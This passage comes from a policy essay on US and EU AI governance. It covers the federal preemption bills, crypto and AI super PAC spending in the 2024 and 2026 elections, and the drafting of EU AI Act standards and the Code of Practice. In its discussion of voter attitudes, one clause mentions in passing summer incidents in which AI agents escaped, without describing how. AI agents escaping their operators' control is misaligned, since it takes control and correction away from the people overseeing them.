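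The case produced no such ruling. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April and that legislators introduced a narrower replacement four days later. Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law keeps consumer notices but drops the bias audit requirement and the diversity provision that the department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). EPIC thinks this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The pending challenge could still delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

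Polis had already been asking legislators for two years to revise the law, so the lawsuit probably added urgency to the repeal rather than causing it. The weaker law gives the companies no lasting protection, because Colorado's legislature could restore the old provisions next year.

The department took a smaller part in xAI's Minnesota case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the department's August filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without becoming a party.

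The Federal Trade Commission tried a different legal theory on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, and since *Loper Bright* they would not have to defer to the commission's reading of its own statute either.

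### The Great American AI Act

The politics had changed by the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. On 12 June, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes this as proof that Congress needs to write proper rules, because officials had to improvise with legal powers designed for other purposes.

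Eight days before the Fable order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party. In an open trade, Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted federal oversight of frontier developers, and Trahan accepted an override of state laws.

Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors licensed by a federal centre with a budget of $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that no agency could have vetoed a model's release.

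In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this covered California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. It also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which in practice means replacing them.

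Bullock thinks the override would have gone much further. The phrase "specifically regulating" is new to federal preemption law, so judges would look for guidance in cases about similar wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, but federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated those operations. By the same reasoning, a state law about the use of chatbots would be overridden if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock lists Colorado's new law and a Texas ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material among the laws likely to be overridden, and thinks some states' child-safety laws for chatbots might be too.

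The draft lost support because of that uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, called the override a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. A commission of House Democrats found the draft inadequate. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors never formally introduced the draft.

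### The FRONTIER Act

They introduced a narrower bill on 23 July instead. According to Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks on feedback and had cut back the override. Under Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning what they disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, or reports of safety incidents. The savings clause preserves general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing.

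A training-data law such as AB 2013 would therefore probably survive, except where a disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover exactly the subjects on the list. Whether they survive might depend on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. If it means obligations that states adopt later, existing laws could remain in force. But the bill bans states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover existing laws too. The list clearly covers a state requirement to get approval before releasing a model, but it may not cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models.

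The federal duties became stronger in one respect. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. Disobeying a suspension could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground, which would protect developers from another improvised order.

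LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. It was still not law in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. In a new summary of the bill published on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The timing suggests that Trahan no longer thought a deal required a ceiling on state protections, since Democrats would soon decide which bills reach a House vote.

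| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties in exchange | Expiry of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws | Almost none | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, plus emergency orders | None |
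| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Builds on the July bill | A floor leaves stricter laws in force |

### One national rule or fifty

The sponsors mainly argue that developers need a single standard. A model released in one state is available in all of them, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy, and voters in other states have no say in it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters warned of "a fifty-state patchwork". On frontier safety, that patchwork is still mostly a prediction. Bullock notes that the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a company can largely satisfy all three with the same documents. State laws differ more on hiring, privacy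 and chatbots, which the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves to the states.

A better argument for federal law is that states lack the staff to regulate this industry well. Illinois requires audits, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and developers pay the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and withdraw licences. It could also demand more than the bare safety framework that Bullock says xAI uses to satisfy California's law.

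The argument for letting states experiment goes back at least to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. One state's AI law can affect the others because developers sell the same models everywhere, but state experiments have still been useful. Some of the June draft's transparency provisions were copied almost word for word from SB 53, which the 2025 moratorium would have stopped. Colorado's legislature reconsidered an ambitious law before it took effect. States have also been able to act while Congress could not agree.

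These arguments allow different answers for different subjects. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on those subjects. The July bill comes close to this, but its duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, while its ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. Smaller developers would therefore be subject to neither the federal duties nor the state rules that the bill bans.

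### Why a permanent ceiling lasts longer

If the June draft became law in January 2027, its override would lapse in January 2030 unless Congress renewed it. Opponents could block renewal with a House majority, 41 Senate votes or a sympathetic president. The July bill covers fewer laws, but its override is much harder to remove because opponents would need a House majority, usually 60 senators and the president's signature.

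An expiry date also gives Congress bargaining power, because lawmakers can ask for stronger duties in exchange for a renewal. Developers with a permanent ceiling don't need a renewal, though they may still have to offer something in return for changes to burdensome federal duties. If the duties are light, developers have little reason to seek changes, and a law that requires few reports and audits produces little evidence that it needs strengthening. A permanent ceiling with light federal duties, like the CAN-SPAM Act, is therefore the combination to watch for.

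The FRONTIER Act's duties are not light as written, but they could become lighter while the ceiling stays in place:

- The Commerce Department would set the minimum standards for safety frameworks and auditors by regulation. A later administration could loosen them without Congress, while only Congress could loosen the ban on state rules.
- The department could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. The bill gives it no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new statute to cover them.
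- Developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks, but the section on state laws has no delayed start. States could lose their powers before the federal duties began.

Congress could fix much of this with a few clauses. It could let the department raise or lower thresholds, and it could suspend the override of state laws whenever federal rules are not in force.

An expiry date does not guarantee that a federal override will end, either. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from taxing internet access for three years. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, by which time ending it would have looked like a tax increase. Bullock similarly worried that the June draft might leave a framework adequate for 2026 in place indefinitely, because new federal laws are so hard to pass. The expiry date would still give opponents a set date to contest the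 override, which the banks' critics did not have in 2004.

### The Congress of January 2027

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends at the start of January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast expects the argument to be about wording, with the House starting from a version that protects stronger state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

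Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and his administration's legislative framework of March 2026 asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" rather than a pure floor. Democrats are unlikely to have the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto, so a pure floor would require Trump to change his mind. A ceiling on a few subjects, with strong federal duties and an expiry date, is a plausible compromise. It is also plausible that Congress will pass no law, in which case states could still act and the Justice Department could keep suing them.

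A federal floor would also cause disputes, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose Congress copied New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. California's 15-day deadline for ordinary incidents would be weaker than the federal one, but its 24-hour deadline for emergencies would be stronger. A judge could keep the 24-hour rule and discard the 15-day one, or treat the two as a single scheme and keep or discard both. If the statute does not settle such questions, developers will ask the courts to do so, as AOL did in 1997.

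## Campaign spending by crypto and AI companies

The outcome of congressional elections will partly determine whether Congress passes a permanent ceiling on state AI laws. Companies have been able to spend unlimited sums on these elections since 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* extended the reasoning of *Bellotti* from referendums to elections for office. They usually spend through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. For the 2026 elections, AI investors and executives set up a super PAC, following a model that the cryptocurrency industry had used two years earlier.

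### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC. Its largest donors include Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and Andreessen Horowitz. It has one affiliate that backs Republicans and another that backs Democrats. The three groups had raised over $102 million by May 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*. By early November, crypto committees together had raised more than $175 million and spent more than $133 million, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024*, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White.

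The biggest share, $40.1 million, went to support Bernie Moreno, a Republican challenging Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. Fairshake spent about $10 million each supporting two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. It spent another $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's Senate primary. Fairshake got the result it wanted in all four races.

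Few voters would have known that crypto was involved. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Fairshake's advertisements "almost never mention crypto, blockchain or the technology industry". Those for Moreno praised his family and his views on energy, and those against Porter attacked her integrity. Politicians knew who had paid for the advertisements, but voters decided on other issues, so crypto regulation remained a matter of quiet politics.

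Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat and later advertised a 91% success rate for 2024. That rate reveals little about its influence, because crypto groups mostly back candidates who would win anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, already had at least a 90% chance of winning. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* adds that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent heavily in some of the same races as Fairshake. AIPAC did not spend against Brown, so Ohio is the strongest evidence of Fairshake's influence. But Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, and he might have lost without the advertisements.

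### What the crypto industry got from Congress

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law written for crypto, which the industry had lobbied for. It sets rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, including Slotkin and Gallego. In July the House also passed a broader bill on crypto markets.

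The margin was too large for Moreno's seat to have decided the vote. If Fairshake's money changed the outcome, it probably did so by influencing legislators it never attacked, who had seen Porter and Brown lose. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The House had already passed a crypto markets bill with 71 Democratic votes in May 2024, after Porter's defeat but well before Brown's. Trump had also promised to help the industry, even though Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race.

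The crypto industry's intent, one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, is easy to show. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The other parts of the test, that the spending changed the law and that the law harmed the public, are much harder to show.

The 2026 election undercut Armstrong's remark. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. His opponent and the national mood had changed, so his win does not show that the money was useless. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came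 from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in funding. Its first filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, eventually gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group.

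Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws. It copied Fairshake's structure, with one arm for each party, and shares some of its staff. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* points out that Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was set up a few months later to oppose it. 

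Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had received $20 million from Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and $40 million by the election. Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on campaigns. It said in June that it had raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

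Both networks draw on people with a financial stake in how governments regulate frontier developers. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he thinks Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

A third camp campaigned against the industry's political spending. Its main super PACs were Guardrails Alliance, funded partly by AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaign veterans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, quotes Guardrails Alliance as aiming to make "AI money politically toxic".

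### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Rogelberg reports that safety-minded super PACs in general spent $19 million supporting him.

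Bores came second on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote, with help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, the large computing facilities that AI runs on. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

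Leading the Future therefore defeated its target, Bores, without getting a friendlier legislator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought one could reasonably argue that the network should have supported Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry. Ball's comments appear in an article that Encode AI reposted.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before they began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin campaigns for AI regulation, so he has reason to favour this account. His account also leaves out the $15 million spent on advertisements supporting Bores. Nobody can tell from one race how much of Bores's rise came from that money and how much from voters' dislike of his attackers.

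### The general election

The two networks spent far less on contested seats in November than in the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered, and its candidates lost all of them. The candidates, all Republicans, were Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint for the House in Montana and Laurie Buckhout for the House in North Carolina. This count makes the network's record look slightly worse than it was. White found that the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary, which she won, and Gage also lists a win outside the safe seats for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat.

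The Democrats whom Public First backed won, among them Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who wrote the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together attacked lost their races, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Gage gives the record as 11 out of 11, which counts Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, twice because both groups attacked him.

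Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

### Two totals for the same election

Published figures for AI groups' spending differ because two organisations keep separate counts.

| Date of figure | Transformer's tracker | White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2026 | More than $50 million | |
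| Mid-August 2026 | | $55.5 million |
| 5 November 2026 | | $79 million |
| 6 November 2026 | $72.3 million | |

The August figure comes from Jenkins (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The summer totals are lower than the November ones because they are earlier, but timing doesn't explain why the later of the two November totals is smaller. The trackers probably differ in which committees they count as AI groups and how quickly they add new filings. For example, the total spent in support of Graham in South Carolina is $3.2 million in Transformer's data, nearly $4.1 million in White's and $4.8 million in press reports. White's headline figure of $250 million isn't directly comparable with the other totals because it includes about $170 million from crypto groups.

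By Transformer's count, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million in these elections, while their opponents spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, one of the groups that favour light regulation, had raised more than it spent.

### Why the industry's candidates lost

The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. A candidate's party predicted these results better than the source of their AI money did. The Republicans Public First backed lost even though their money came from the side that wanted more regulation. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

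Public attention may also have made the money a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when a research firm asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th. People asked about one issue often call it important, so the ranking may be the better guide, though it predates the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures are good evidence of voters' views on data centres, but people can object to a data centre near their homes without having any view on safety frameworks.

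Leading the Future may have chosen its races badly. That criticism is fair for the Bores campaign, where the likely alternative also wanted regulation, but less fair for South Carolina, which had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998. Three races are also very few to judge by. If each had been an independent coin toss, the network would have had a one-in-eight chance of losing all three, and a national swing makes a run of losses more likely.

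Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could compare the Republicans who got AI money with Republicans in equally close seats who did not. If both groups fell short of expectations by the same amount, the wave explains the losses, and if the funded candidates did worse, the money may have hurt them. An experiment could show voters the same advertisement with and without its sponsor's name, to test whether AI money puts them off. Forecasts from the day of each large purchase would show whether the network was backing candidates who were already unlikely to win. Primary results would also help, because a swing from one party to the other cannot affect a contest between members of the same party.

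The difference from crypto in 2024 does fit Culpepper's theory, because Fairshake spent on an issue few voters followed, while reporters covered Leading the Future's donors from the start. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that crypto's strategy does not work for AI. Fairshake's losses in 2026 suggest it may not work reliably for crypto either.

### Whether threats deter legislators

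A super PAC can lose elections and still get the laws it wants if legislators avoid provoking it. Kovacevich thinks both networks' strategies include sending signals to politicians. Leading the Future signals that it will attack those who push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First signals that it will help those who lead on regulation.

The most suggestive evidence comes from New York. In late 2025, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $118,350 against Bores in a week. Shortly after the advertisements began, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of his bill, and she signed one in December. The timing is consistent with the advertisements having deterred Hochul from signing the stronger bill, but they attacked Bores, who was running for a different office, and companies could also lobby her directly. An article reposted by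 The Greek Courier (2026) also reports secondhand that campaign operatives in both parties privately thought every candidate in a competitive primary had to take the network's money into account.

Other politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a state Senate seat. Lasher kept supporting regulation while watching what happened to Bores. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future also weakened its own threat by spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

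These cases probably understate deterrence, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill never becomes a target and never makes the news. A better test, which nobody appears to have done yet, would compare legislators who were running again with those who were retiring and had nothing to fear from a super PAC. If only those running again sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025, the threat would be a likely reason.

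So far there is no good evidence that campaign spending by AI companies has secured a policy, and only circumstantial evidence that crypto spending did. If crypto spending helped pass the GENIUS Act, that law will probably be a more lasting gain for the industry than any of the seats Fairshake helped to win.

### Plans for 2028

All three camps say they will continue. Leading the Future calls its work "a multi-cycle effort" and says 2028 "will show who actually cares". Hashim and Irwin expect its 2028 plan to be much more partisan. Public First's Brad Carson said after the election that "we showed our might". Guardrails Alliance still wants to make AI money a burden for any candidate who takes it. None of the three has published a detailed plan.

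Leading the Future has a little over $20 million left but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, regrets donating at all, according to his spokesman. Conway also broke with Fairshake in 2024, when it spent against Brown. A more partisan strategy would make it harder to win back Democratic donors like him, and the network may need Democratic votes for any federal law it wants before 2029.

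## Technical standards and implementing rules under the EU AI Act

Campaign money has most of its influence before a law exists. The EU AI Act has also given companies an opportunity to influence the rules after its passage, because it left much of its detail to documents that others would write later. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses such as hiring will mostly follow technical standards written by a private committee. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice, which outside experts wrote in consultation with the developers. Few voters will read either, so both are good examples of what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

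### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

The act requires, for example, that the data used to train a high-risk system be sufficiently representative, but it does not say how representative is enough. A harmonised standard turns a duty like this into steps that an engineer can follow. It gets its legal force in stages:

1. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write it. In May 2023 the Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
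2. Experts draft the text in the working groups of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
3. The draft goes out for public comment. Anyone from a member country can respond, even without belonging to its national body, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2025).
4. The national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the result against the act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

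Once the Commission has cited a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is the easiest. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, and in 2024 it ruled that the public has a right to see them.

Some parts of the AI Act are hard to turn into technical standards. The mathematician James Davenport leads the group drafting the standard on data. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, list clauses on governing data sets and removing bias. But the group did not standardise a provision that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias when this is "strictly necessary". This was because the provision is a permission rather than a requirement, and the committee lacked the knowledge to define "strictly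 necessary".

### Who drafts and who votes

A company joins the standard-setting process through a national standards body, usually for a fee, and one with offices in several countries can join several bodies. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests have a legal right to take part and receive EU money to do so, but they cannot vote. Consultants do not have to say whose interests they are paid to represent.

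CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Google was the only one of the five frontier developers named at the start that appeared in the count.

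The European Commission cites a different survey, which the committee's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the membership. The two results are closer than they look, because the observatory's count would also have put people from outside industry above half if seven of its 24 consultants had described themselves as independent. Neither survey is a reliable census. The Commission has estimated that the committee has more than 200 experts, and the public cannot access the internal survey's results.

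The few national bodies that publish their membership provide better evidence, and these bodies also cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the AI committees of France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain, whose standards body takes part despite Brexit. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, but has more chance than most to influence that position beforehand.

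Only some committee members write the standards. An official on one national committee told the observatory that about twenty people there followed the subject and at most five did the writing. Companies that already have internal policies can offer them as a first draft, and the closer the standard stays to those policies, the less the companies have to change.

### The dispute over an international standard

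The clearest record of what large companies wanted concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one.

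Companies that sell worldwide have an ordinary reason to want one standard everywhere. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The committee eventually agreed to review the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission ruled that the standard did not meet the act's requirements.

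The companies therefore lost on the main point, but the argument delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of the observatory's interviewees suspected that companies welcomed the delay. They offered no documents to prove it, and a real disagreement over the definition of risk would also have taken time.

### The Code of Practice

The harmonised standards that the Commission has requested cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the act provides for a code of practice, partly because a code is quicker to write. The Commission appointed 13 experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback. Developers also met with the experts in separate workshops that other participants did not attend.

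Euronews (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the same investigation found that civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. The US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

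Critics are particularly concerned about how the treatment of large-scale discrimination changed between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, included it among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final version, in July 2025, requires all of these developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which can include threats to fundamental rights.

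Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies fought hard against rules for the most advanced models and had already weakened the act's duties on general-purpose models. That makes pressure on the Code plausible, but it does not tie any company to this change. There was also a reason to shorten the list that was unrelated to lobbying, since discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and the act's high-risk rules already cover many such uses. To show that companies caused the change, researchers would need to compare their submissions with each draft and find out how the chairs assessed them.

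OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission, and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", TechInformed reports. Meta did not sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act (Euronews, 2025). Developers that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

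When the Code was finished, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended it to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP). She was trying to persuade companies to sign, but her words also describe what critics object to. Meta's refusal to sign does not prove that the Code is strict, because a company can reject a text that its own lobbying has softened.

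### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope). Generators of synthetic text, images, audio and video that were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

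The Omnibus loosened parts of the act, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also banned more uses of AI and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement. The Commission's powers over those models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus therefore helped companies that sell high-risk systems more than it helped frontier developers, except where a developer sells such systems itself.

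Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that the wider package of digital reforms resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission gave competitiveness and lighter administrative burdens as its reasons for the package.

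The missing standards also made the case for delay much stronger, because companies would have had to obey broad duties with no agreed way to show that they had. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards or other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in 2027 and 2028, but the Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates. Slow work in a standards committee can help postpone the law itself, whether or not anybody planned it. The postponement ends automatically unless legislators extend it, and they passed this one in about eight months.

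### Technical knowledge and unequal resources

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that turning legal duties into specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Companies also have to use the specifications. A test that no laboratory can repeat, or a limit that no existing system can meet, would not protect anyone. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the stricter rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replies that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

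Critics accept that engineers are needed but object that other participants cannot afford to keep up with them. The EU gives the four organisations with a right to take part a combined €4.2 million or so a year for standards on all subjects, not just AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000. Experts typically pay their own travel costs, and one nonprofit told the observatory that it had waited nine months for access to documents. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have the advantage. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, had already found that most experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part.

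The outsiders have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are three of the most important. The consumers' organisation has experts in every working group.

Engineers can explain how to measure the difference between a hiring system's error rates for men and women, but their knowledge does not determine how large a difference the law should tolerate. The act requires risks to be "acceptable" and leaves such judgments to the same standards committee. More money for civil society groups would make the discussion fairer, but a private body would still be making a political choice.

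### Public comments in the United States

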